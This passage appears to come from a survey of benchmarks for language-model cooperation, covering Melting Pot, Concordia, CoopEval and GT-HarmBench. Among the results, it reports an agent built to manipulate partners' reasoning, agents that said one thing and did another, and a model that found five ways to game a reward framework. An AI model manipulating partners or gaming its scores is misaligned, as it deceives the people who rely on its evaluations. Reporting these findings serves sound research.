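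*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) reports how one trained team divided the work in 150-step episodes. Three agents ate 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved. This adds up to about 175 apples, but the team averaged 93 per episode, so the counts probably don't describe a typical episode. As a worked example, suppose the three harvesters ate 58 apples each and the other four agents ate none.

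Melting Pot's main score is the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the focal agents alone. The episode above would produce very different scores depending on which players were under test:

| Mode | Focal agents | Focal per-capita return |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | one harvester | 58 |
| Visitor | one cleaner | 0 |
| Resident | three harvesters, two others | 34.8 |
| Resident | one harvester, four others | 11.6 |

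A visiting agent that leaves the cleaning to the background agents scores 58, while one that helps them scores 0. The measure therefore rewards free riding unless the background agents respond to it, for example by cleaning less. Agapiou and colleagues chose this measure because it works across the whole suite, whereas the total reward of all players is always zero in purely competitive games. They suggest also measuring the background population's return, which can show whether the focal agents did well at that population's expense.

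### Concordia's game master

Players in Cleanup can't talk. Concordia, an open-source platform from Google DeepMind, simulates a world in text instead of on a grid. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) uses the platform to apply Melting Pot's method to language-model agents.

Each agent reads a description of its situation and writes, in ordinary language, what it will try to do. A language model acts as game master, like the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game. It decides what happens, announces the event and tells each agent what it can observe. Another model-based component turns the outcome into points. In one bargaining game, an agent selling bruised apples said it had paid two coins apiece for them and asked for one and a half. When the buyer offered one, the seller came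 down to one and a quarter.

The contest used five substrates:

- *Pub Coordination*: friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same place, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- *Haggling*: two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- *Labor Collective Action*: workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss raises everyone's wages, but anyone who keeps working earns that day's pay.
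- *State Formation*: the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to win support for it at home.
- *Reality Show*: contestants talk and then play the prisoner's dilemma or a similar game.

Smith and colleagues wanted scenarios to be "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that a focal agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. To build such a scenario, the designers first divide the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. They then choose background agents, such as naive altruists, stubborn players or conditional cooperators, so that the focal agent can reach its goal only by finding gains it shares with others.

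A scenario is a triple G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩, where E is the substrate, ρ is the background agents' strategy and m is the mode, resident or visitor. A focal agent with strategy π receives the score s(G, π), which depends on the proportion of all agents in the scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies, so it can raise its score by changing what others do. For example, if five focal workers go on strike and persuade one of two background workers to join them, that proportion is 6/7, or 86%.

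In practice, the contest scored agents by their individual returns, rescaled for each scenario as

(return − lowest possible return) / (highest possible return − lowest possible return).

This is a fair substitute for s(G, π) only if individual success requires cooperation. Smith and colleagues designed most scenarios that way, but they also included some uncooperative background populations, and agents could exploit other players' mistakes in the test scenarios. One entrant built an agent to manipulate its partners' reasoning by repeating their statements in altered form. Some contest points may therefore reflect exploitation.

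### The NeurIPS 2024 contest

The contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. All agents ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams supplied only the scaffold around it. The contest therefore compared scaffolds, whereas most benchmarks compare models inside one scaffold. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 new ones.

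The average score was 0.426 on the scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo, a rating system from chess based on who beats whom. MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, came first with a rating of 1588, and the baseline came 16th of 26 with 1477. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 111 points means the higher-rated player wins about 65% of the time.

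Five leading entrants and the baseline then played one another:

| Agent | Elo on the 14 new scenarios | Elo among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |

The two columns come from different pools of players, so only the order within each column is informative. MegaMind fell from first place to last when its partners were the other finalists, although three alternative ranking methods placed it fourth. The winner, cgcal, looked for common ground with other agents while also considering its own expected profit. In the earlier round it had finished anywhere from 2nd to 13th, depending on how the organisers combined the results. Because the rankings varied this much, the evidence that any one scaffold is best is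 fairly weak.

Before the contest, the designers tagged each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour (enforcing norms). A separate analysis found that persuasion was the main skill separating the best agents from the baseline, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at enforcing norms.

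These results are hard to tie to specific abilities. The persuasion tag applies to every substrate except Haggling, so its effect is hard to separate from whatever else makes Haggling easier. The tag for discouraging antisocial behaviour applies only to Reality Show and Labor Collective Action. The contest also used Gemma, a small model from 2024, which limits what it can show about current agents. Gemma sometimes produced irrelevant text, and participants reported agents that said one thing and did another. Several participants also reported much higher scores in development than in the final test, which suggests that they had fitted their scaffolds to the public scenarios.

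### Realism and noise

A game master lets designers score behaviour that a grid world cannot represent. An agent in State Formation can appeal to a rival's fear of raiders or propose joint patrols, even if nobody programmed those moves in advance. Concordia is therefore better suited to testing persuasion than Cleanup, where a player can influence others only through its actions on the map.

The drawback of Concordia is that language models make judgments at several points between an agent's choice and its score. In Cleanup, the simulator counts the apples, and an identical series of events always earns the same points. A Concordia game master might accept an argument in one run and dismiss it in another. This random variation averages out over many runs, but a consistent bias does not. If the game master favours confident or long-winded speakers, for example, those agents will look more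 cooperative however often the organisers repeat the test. The organisers could check for such bias by giving several game masters the same sequence of attempted actions and comparing the scores.

### Changing the world as well as the partners

Melting Pot lets agents learn the substrate before the test, but *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does not. Its version of Cleanup has 15 kinds of waste, which an agent can clean up only by picking up two tools in the right order. There are 57,657,600 possible sets of rules, and agents have to find out by experiment which one applies. Each episode has five trials with the same map and rules. Agents can't talk to one another, but they keep notes between trials.

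Guo and colleagues first tested teams of five copies of the same model. Most teams improved after the first trial, but in nearly all of them fewer agents did the cleaning as time went on. The researchers measured this with an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σᵢsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the team's cleaning. It equals 5 if all five agents clean equally and 2 if two agents do all the cleaning in equal shares. The agents' notes suggest why fewer of them cleaned. After a good trial, one agent wrote that it could leave the cleaning to the others and concentrate on the apples. Each agent sees only its own reward, so it may not notice how much a good harvest depends on the cleaners.

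The researchers also built a version of Commons Harvest, where apples regrow by the same kind of rule as in Perolat and colleagues' simulation. Every team ate its last apple before the trial ended, but the apples lasted much longer for teams of Claude Opus 5.5 than for the others.

In mixed teams, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and three open-source models controlled one agent each. In Cleanup, Claude did more of the cleaning itself when others weren't cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any same-model team except Claude's own, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In Harvest, Claude soon stopped leaving apples unpicked so that more could grow, because the others ate them, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for the less restrained models.

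The difference comes from what a single cooperator can do. An agent that cleans the river produces something extra for everybody, even if no one else contributes, while an agent that leaves an apple on the tree only makes it available to the next harvester. The exact returns are uncertain because each model played just three episodes per game, but this reasoning doesn't depend on them.

### Trained specialists and shared programs

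Mao and Perrault used much smaller models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. At each decision, software gave an agent a menu of currently possible actions, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple", and then carried out its choice. They trained a separate small set of weights for each agent, using the team's total reward. The models collected no apples in Cleanup without training, but a trained team built on one 4-billion-parameter model averaged 93. When all seven agents shared one set of trained weights, they averaged 0.1, because they couldn't hold different roles.

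This specialisation makes a team efficient but also makes each agent depend on its teammates. An agent that has learned only to clean would be of little use among six other cleaners, and one that has learned only to harvest would run out of apples if all its partners harvested too. Mao and Perrault evaluated the team as a unit, so its 93 apples don't show how its members would do with strangers.

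Their tests in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, show that a team score can even overstate cooperation. In one kitchen, the trained pair made 6.8 deliveries per episode, but the cooks never handed each other anything, and one of them chose to wait 72% of the time. Each cook could also deliver soup alone in that kitchen. In a second kitchen, where neither cook could reach everything needed for a soup, the pair made 7.6 deliveries and each cook alone made none. Testing each cook alone is a simple way to check whether a high score required a partner.

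In Commons Harvest, by contrast, the reward understated the effect of training. It rose only from about 77 to 98 apples, but the untrained team had destroyed all six apple patches by about step 200, while the trained team still had 2.5 patches on average at step 400.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write each agent's policy as a Python program and revise it three times, using feedback from simulations with ten agents. In this version of Cleanup, an agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 point for firing the cleaning beam. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs earned the group 1.79 points per step when the model received only the average reward between revisions, and 2.75 when it also received measures such as equality and sustainability. Equality rose from 0.13 to 0.54. Gallego attributes the improvement to the extra measures showing whether a low reward comes from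 too few cleaners or too many. Sustainability falls when too few agents clean and the apples run out early, and equality falls when too many agents lose points cleaning while others harvest.

However, all ten agents ran the same program. A program can decide who cleans by assigning each agent a role by number, which works only if all the other agents follow the same assignments. Gallego also found that such scores need protection from programs that manipulate them. When instructed to attack the framework, Claude Opus 4.6 found five ways to do so, which raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the measured social outcomes.

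### Two studies of strangers with a common goal

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on Cat & Dog and eight other small games, using two types of agent. A text agent chooses each action when its turn comes, while a code agent writes a complete program before the game starts. Both types were told they would play with independently developed partners, and both did badly. As text agents, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games.

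In Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither code was inherently preferable, then decided that "light on" usually means the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to naturally mean a dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution of removing the wall. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often.

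Code agents tended to be even more brittle. Many matched animals to signals by order, putting "cat" before "dog" alphabetically, but they ordered the signals differently. Some put "on" first, so a lit light meant a cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so a lit light meant a dog. A German description would reverse the order of the animals, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Hayler and colleagues then added a short set of principles to the prompt, telling agents to avoid any convention they could swap for an equivalent one. With these principles, text agents in Cat & Dog consistently removed the wall. The principles reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. They also made agents too cautious in games where partners had time to establish a convention during play.

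Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues obtained very different results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, a preprint dated 30 November 2026. They gave newer models a coding environment and two hours to write a program, run it against itself and improve it. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt. They instructed the model to prepare for independently written partners and to treat self-play only as a check of basic competence. The finished programs then played without further help from a language model.

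The table shows average scores across six kitchens in Overcooked V2, a version of the game designed to test coordination with unfamiliar partners. Cross-play here means pairing programs or agents from separate runs of the same method.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play (training that discourages arbitrary conventions) | 142 | 15 |
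| Fictitious Co-Play (training with a varied set of partners) | 58 | 16 |
| Code by GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 66 |
| Code by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs written by different models also worked together, and Astra and Fable made the best mixed pair. Memorised solutions probably don't explain much of this. Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens or describe the difficulties they pose. In a new kitchen the researchers designed, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 with copies of themselves and 31 in cross-play, while Astra's programs scored 74 and 66.

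### Why code may help

Over a huge number of games, ordinary self-play training strengthens any habit that raises the score, including habits that only a copy of the agent would understand. A model that writes a program can decide against such a habit because a stranger wouldn't share it. It can also write instructions for handling a partner that does something unexpected. Some of the programs in Chirra and colleagues' study signalled which convention they would use, detected when the partner departed from it and switched to another. During development, Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its program against.

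Hayler and colleagues' code agents did badly, so code alone isn't enough. Those agents were older models that wrote their programs in one pass, and Chirra and colleagues found that repeated testing and revision were essential for consistently good cross-play. The goal matters too. When they told the same models to maximise self-play instead, the gap between self-play and cross-play grew, and it was larger for more capable models. Strong programmers can evidently write programs that rely on private conventions as easily as programs that work with unfamiliar partners.

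Language models may also coordinate well because they learned from similar text and default to the same solutions. This would help them less with people or other kinds of software. Chirra and colleagues examined this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Fable's programs scored 19.3 out of 25 with bots trained on human games, about the same as the best earlier method's 19.7. With a bot that follows conventions popular among human players, they scored 14.9 without instructions and 20.3 after the model was given a description of those conventions. The earlier methods scored less than 6 with that bot.

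The written programs were weaker at Hanabi, where players must draw inferences from a long series of hints. Fable's programs scored 19.5 in cross-play between separate runs, or 20.8 with the conventions, while the best standard training reached 24.4. Chirra and colleagues then trained a neural network by self-play while rewarding it for matching the moves of a written program. Networks guided by Astra's programs scored 24.1 in cross-play and 22.0 with the convention-following bot, which scores 21.1 with a copy of itself.

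All the games in these two studies give both partners the same score, so neither can gain by exploiting the other. In Cleanup, Gallego's programs could gain that way, but they played only with copies of themselves. A Melting Pot scenario with a written program as the visitor would test how it handles partners that are unfamiliar and can gain by exploiting it.

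## Social dilemmas with contracts, mediators and reputation: CoopEval

When agents can gain by exploiting their partners, designers can either build warier agents or change the rules to remove that gain. *CoopEval* tests changes to the rules. Six language models play four social dilemmas, first under the basic rules and then with repetition, reputation, a mediator or a contract. Agents choose among two to four actions, with the payoffs listed in the prompt, and don't have to learn a map or track a stock of fish.

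### Four games

- *Prisoner's dilemma*: cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0.
- *Public goods game*: three players each have 1 point, which they can keep or put into a common pool. The simulator multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point. Everyone ends up with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
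- *Traveler's dilemma*: two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Undercutting a matching price by 1 always pays, so step-by-step reasoning leads both sellers down to 2.
- *Trust game*: an investor who has already put $1 into a business decides whether to add $4. The business quadruples the money, and its owner, who can't see the investor's decision, either splits the result or keeps it all. If the investor adds the $4 and the owner shares, each gets 10 points. The owner always earns more by keeping everything, so an investor who foresees this holds back the $4.

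The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Together they made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompt labels the actions A0, A1 and so on, and omits the game's name. The objective it gives each agent is to maximise its own total points. Agents answer with a probability for each action, and the simulator draws the action from those probabilities.

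### The rules of each mechanism

Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of playing another round after each one, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. The game lasts five rounds on average, so two agents that always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma expect 10 points each. An agent that defects from the start, against a partner that cooperates until the first defection and never again, gets 3 points in the first round and expects about 4 in the rest of the game.

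Under the reputation mechanism, agents get a new partner at random each round. In the simpler version, Reputation−, they see the partner's recent games. In Reputation+, they also see the recent games of the partner's earlier partners, and so on. This extra history can help agents tell whether a past defection was selfish or punished another defector.

**Mediation.** Each agent proposes a mediator, a rule that sets the action for the players who delegate to it, depending on how many do. The agents then vote by approving as many proposals as they like, and the proposal with the most approvals wins. Each agent can delegate to the winning mediator or choose its own action.

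**Contracts.** Agents propose contracts and vote on them in the same way. For each action, a contract sets a payment that the player taking it makes to the other players or receives from them. The contract applies only if everyone signs, and the simulator then enforces it.

The table below shows one player's points in the prisoner's dilemma. In this example, the contract transfers 2 points from a defector to its partner. The mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does.

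| Mechanism | Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperate | 2 | 0 | – |
| None | Defect | 3 | 1 | – |
| Contract | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | – |
| Contract | Defect | 1 | 1 | – |
| Mediator | Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mediator | Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediator | Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Without a mechanism, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Under the contract, cooperating earns 1 point more, whatever the partner does, even though the contract only moves points between the players. Delegating to the mediator never earns less than defecting, because the mediator defects on the agent's behalf if the partner doesn't delegate. If the partner also delegates, delegating earns more than defecting.

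CoopEval proves a general version of this result. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, then contracts and mediation can each make that outcome stable at every stage of play. Repetition and Reputation+ can do the same if another round is likely enough. For Reputation−, the paper proves a weaker form of stability. Universal defection also remains stable under all the mechanisms, since agents can, for example, refuse to sign. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible among selfish agents, and the experiment tests whether language models cooperate in practice.

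### Scores by mechanism and game

Because the games have different payoff scales, CoopEval rescales each payoff like the welfare measure described earlier, with universal defection at 0 and full cooperation at 1. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the group's average score equals its cooperation rate, because each cooperative choice adds the same amount to the total. In the trust game, however, a group can score a perfect 1 even when one player exploits the other. If the investor adds the $4 and the owner keeps everything, they get 0 and 20 points. Their average is 10, the same as if the owner had shared.

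These are the average scores across all six models:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
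| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated often. It cooperated about half the time in most games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, one model in six cooperating half the time would by itself produce a score of 0.08, so the other five added very little to the score.

Almost all of the lead that contracts have comes from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts and mediation are within 0.05 of each other, and repetition beats both in the trust game. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. Proposed mediators failed more often there, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not reliably delegate even to a winning mediator.

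A high score under contracts also requires less of most agents than the same score under repetition. The group needs only one good proposal, and once everyone has signed it, an agent can cooperate by choosing the action with the higher payoff. Tewolde, who co-led the CoopEval study, suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators work well because their effects are easy for agents to see, whereas reputation requires an agent to interpret a history and predict behaviour from it. Tewolde also cautions that the study compares particular implementations and that others could rank differently.

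The ranking of mechanisms changes in the stag hunt, which CoopEval ran as a separate check. Two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together is stable even without a mechanism, so agents need only enough confidence in each other. They averaged 3.67 out of 5 points without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with Reputation−. Contracts came last among the mechanisms, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still did poorly with them.

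### Scores by model

| Model | None | Reputation− | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

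These scores measure how many points each model earned, not how much it cooperated. GPT-4o has the lowest score without a mechanism because it cooperated and the other models took advantage of it. Both Gemini versions score above 1 with contracts because payments from other players raised their income above the full-cooperation level.

Claude's low score with contracts comes mostly from the public goods game. It earned an average of 0.85 points there, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although this figure varied widely between repeats. CoopEval reports that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, so a developer who used this column to choose a cooperative model would penalise Claude for generosity.

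### New partners every round

The score was 0.59 with repetition, but when partners changed every round it fell to 0.32 with the simpler record and 0.23 with the longer one. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before there was any record to read, all the models except Gemini already free-rode or undercut at least half the time.

Agents also made poor use of the records they had. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round, which could be a sensible punishment. They cooperated more with a partner that had just cooperated, but still less than with one that had no history. In their written reasoning, agents mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of reputation decisions and almost never mentioned returning a favour.

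In the prisoner's dilemma, the Reputation− score fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. One would expect the opposite, since a reputation is worth more in a longer game. Repetition scores stayed between 0.77 and 0.86 over the same range, which is consistent with theory, because a 50% chance of another round is already enough to sustain cooperation between two fixed partners.

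### Letting successful models spread

Users may switch to whichever models earn the most. To simulate this, the researchers start with equal shares of the six models and update the shares 1,000 times. If xᵢ is model i's share and fᵢ its average payoff against the current mix, the new share is

xᵢ · exp(0.1 · fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ · exp(0.1 · fⱼ).

Without a mechanism, this selection lowers the average score from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o disappears. It raises the score to 0.99 with repetition and to about 1.00 with mediation or contracts. CoopEval does not run this calculation for reputation, because partners change too often for fixed match-ups.

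No model learns during this process. The simulation reuses the payoffs from the original matches and changes only how common each model is. The final score therefore measures how the surviving models treat one another. With repetition, the public goods score rises from 0.33 to 0.99, so some of the models must already have cooperated almost perfectly with each other. The result is good evidence that these mechanisms reward cooperation among these six models, but a new model that had learned to exploit the survivors could still change the outcome.

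### Reasoning and defection

An earlier paper, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), linked defection to reasoning. It compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, using 100 trials of each one-shot game.

| Developer | Model without / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
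| OpenAI | GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. In the table, however, DeepSeek-V3 defected almost every time without explicit reasoning, and Claude cooperated almost every time with it.

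Reasoning models differ from non-reasoning models in many aspects of their training, so these pairs can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Li and Shirado's test on GPT-4o alone is better evidence. When they had it work through 15 steps before deciding, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. But the content of the steps may matter as well as their number, since GPT-4o wrote them itself and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

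This test may also explain why GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's public goods games but only about 20% of CoopEval's. The incentive is the same in both, since a contributor gets back half of what it puts in. But CoopEval had GPT-4o reason step by step, which cut its cooperation to a third in the earlier study. CoopEval's instruction to maximise points and its request for probabilities may account for the rest.

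CoopEval also found that Qwen3-30B and one version of Gemini 3 Flash, which don't use reasoning, defected as consistently as the other models. The paper speculates that this is because developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models.

Li and Shirado's repeated public goods games show that defection lowers a group's earnings. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points each on average over ten rounds, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on and the whole group earned less.

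### The same dilemma as a story about global risk

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, found much more cooperation in one-shot games. They had GPT-5.1 turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories, each with the structure of one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. The story describes the outcomes without numbers. The model being tested advises one side, and a second copy separately advises the other.

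Both copies cooperated in 47% of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, averaged over 15 models. An earlier version of the benchmark, with 2,009 scenarios, gave 44%. Rates ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. Two of the models that nearly always defected in CoopEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, reached 75% and 59% here, but Gemini 3 Flash reached only 18%.

Cobben and colleagues count a game as cooperative only if both copies cooperate, which makes the contrast with CoopEval look smaller than it is. If both copies cooperate in 47% of games, between 47% and 73.5% of individual choices are cooperative. The share reaches 73.5% if exactly one copy defects in all the remaining games.

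Most of the difference seems to come from the story. When Cobben and colleagues removed it and showed only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Keeping the story but adding numerical payoffs had a smaller effect, lowering the rate of socially best outcomes by 10.6 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken (a game in which mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both players). GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash changed a lot, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed.

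A story also gives a model reasons to cooperate that are unrelated to the other player. For example, limiting autonomous weapons protects civilians, who have no payoffs in the game. A model may recommend such limits because of the risk to civilians, or because it has learned to favour the option that sounds safer. Some of the cooperation in GT-HarmBench may therefore be caution about dangerous technology.

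The two benchmarks also use the word "contract" for different things, which may be why their results on contracts seem to disagree. A CoopEval contract changes the payoffs, whereas a GT-HarmBench contract is a passage in the prompt describing a binding agreement about what players will do. Adding that passage raised the rate of socially best outcomes by only 3 percentage points, while adding a mediator raised it by 31. In Chicken, models that read in the contract that the other side would give way often pressed ahead, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

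The mediator in GT-HarmBench only recommends an action to each side. A recommendation doesn't change the incentive to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, so CoopEval lists recommendations among the mechanisms that can't solve one. Yet the mediator brought the overall rate of best outcomes to about 93%. Prisoner's dilemmas make up nearly a third of the scenarios, so both copies must have cooperated in at least about three-quarters of them. The models seem to have followed the advice even when ignoring it would have given them a higher payoff.

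### Telling agents how alike they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) kept CoopEval's goal of maximising one's own points but added a sentence telling each agent how similar its decision-making was to its partner's, from 0% to 100%. A selfish agent might cooperate with a near-copy because its choice is evidence of what the copy will choose. This reasoning is valid under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, because an agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's.

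Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2b + 0 · (1 − b) = 2b on average, and defecting earns 1. Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting if b is above 0.5.

Six of nine models behaved roughly this way, always defecting at 0% similarity, always cooperating at 100%, and reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of a partner's cooperation by 3 points, the formula's threshold fell to 20%, and three of the five retested models moved close to full cooperation at between 10% and 30% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 80% similarity and then fell to zero.

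The goal in the prompt stayed the same throughout, so a model can go from never cooperating to always cooperating without becoming any less selfish. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned their own payoff at every similarity level and rarely mentioned the group's welfare, which supports this reading.

Some models also responded to meaningless similarity scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the prompt stated that the scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores but still cooperated in a quarter to two-thirds of cases when the score was 100%. These models may be cooperating partly because of the word "similar", when their choice is supposed to depend on the calculation.

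### Selfishness or obedience

The instructions in CoopEval give each agent one objective, to earn points for itself, and an agent that defects in a single game earns more of them. The researchers chose this objective because game theory assumes that payoffs include everything a player cares about. The baseline score of 0.07 therefore shows that recent models can competently pursue a stated goal, but it is weak evidence that they are selfish when they haven't been given that goal.

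In some runs, GPT-4o worked out that one action was always better but still mixed its choices to "stay unpredictable". Failing to follow its own reasoning can lead it to cooperate by accident, so its higher cooperation rate isn't a sign of kindness either.

Obedience doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour, though. In Yadav and colleagues' simulation, o3 was told to maximise the group's revenue but still withheld information it could have shared at no loss to itself. Claude went against its instructions in the opposite way, by being generous under contracts.

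Models may also be recalling a textbook answer. CoopEval's prompts hide the names of the games and actions, but in one published response Gemini 3 Flash identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs and then derived the standard solution. A model that recognises the game might defect even if it were not told to maximise its points, because it treats the prompt as a game theory exercise.

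A direct test would keep CoopEval's games and change only the sentence that states the goal. One group of agents would be told to maximise their own points, another to maximise the total, and a third would be given no goal. Obedient agents would defect in the first group and cooperate in the second. The third group would show how agents behave by default, but defection there could come from either selfishness or recall. Repeating all three versions with the payoffs told as a story would help separate these, since a model is less likely to recognise an exercise when it reads about two neighbours sharing a well. The stakes would have to be mundane, so that caution about dangerous technology isn't mistaken for cooperation.

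## Long tasks with a common goal: AgentWorld and COOP²

In CoopEval's games, an agent can gain by exploiting the others. Agents on a team with a single shared goal have no such incentive, but checking whether they finished the task isn't enough to measure cooperation, because one able agent may have done all the work. In one of Mao and Perrault's Overcooked kitchens, for example, two cooks delivered soup regularly without ever handing each other anything.

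### When one agent does all the work

Training can make agents rely on one another in this way. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines a system in which a "meta-thinking" agent guides the approach to a problem and a reasoning agent works through the steps. The study estimated how much each agent's steps influenced what came next. After training, the reasoning agent contributed much less than its partner and often wrote nothing at intermediate steps. These blanks led to wrong answers, so the problem was partly visible in the final score, but it would not have been if the partner had been strong enough to finish alone.

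*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar problem in systems where one agent assigns work to others. If all the agents share one reward, the delegating agent can learn to send nearly everything to a worker that is only slightly better than the rest.

Yadav and colleagues compute a Gini coefficient over agents' output. It can reveal that one agent is doing all the work when every agent hands in its own tasks, but not when the work forms a chain. If a lumberjack cuts wood, a woodworker turns it into sticks and a wizard makes a staff from them, only the wizard has any finished output, even though it depended on the other two.

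### Milestones and a judge

An earlier benchmark, by Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, splits each task into milestones. The tasks include writing a research proposal, building structures in Minecraft and diagnosing database faults. A language model follows the run, decides when the team has reached a milestone and notes which agents contributed. If there are N agents and M milestones, and agent j contributed to nⱼ of them, the team's score is

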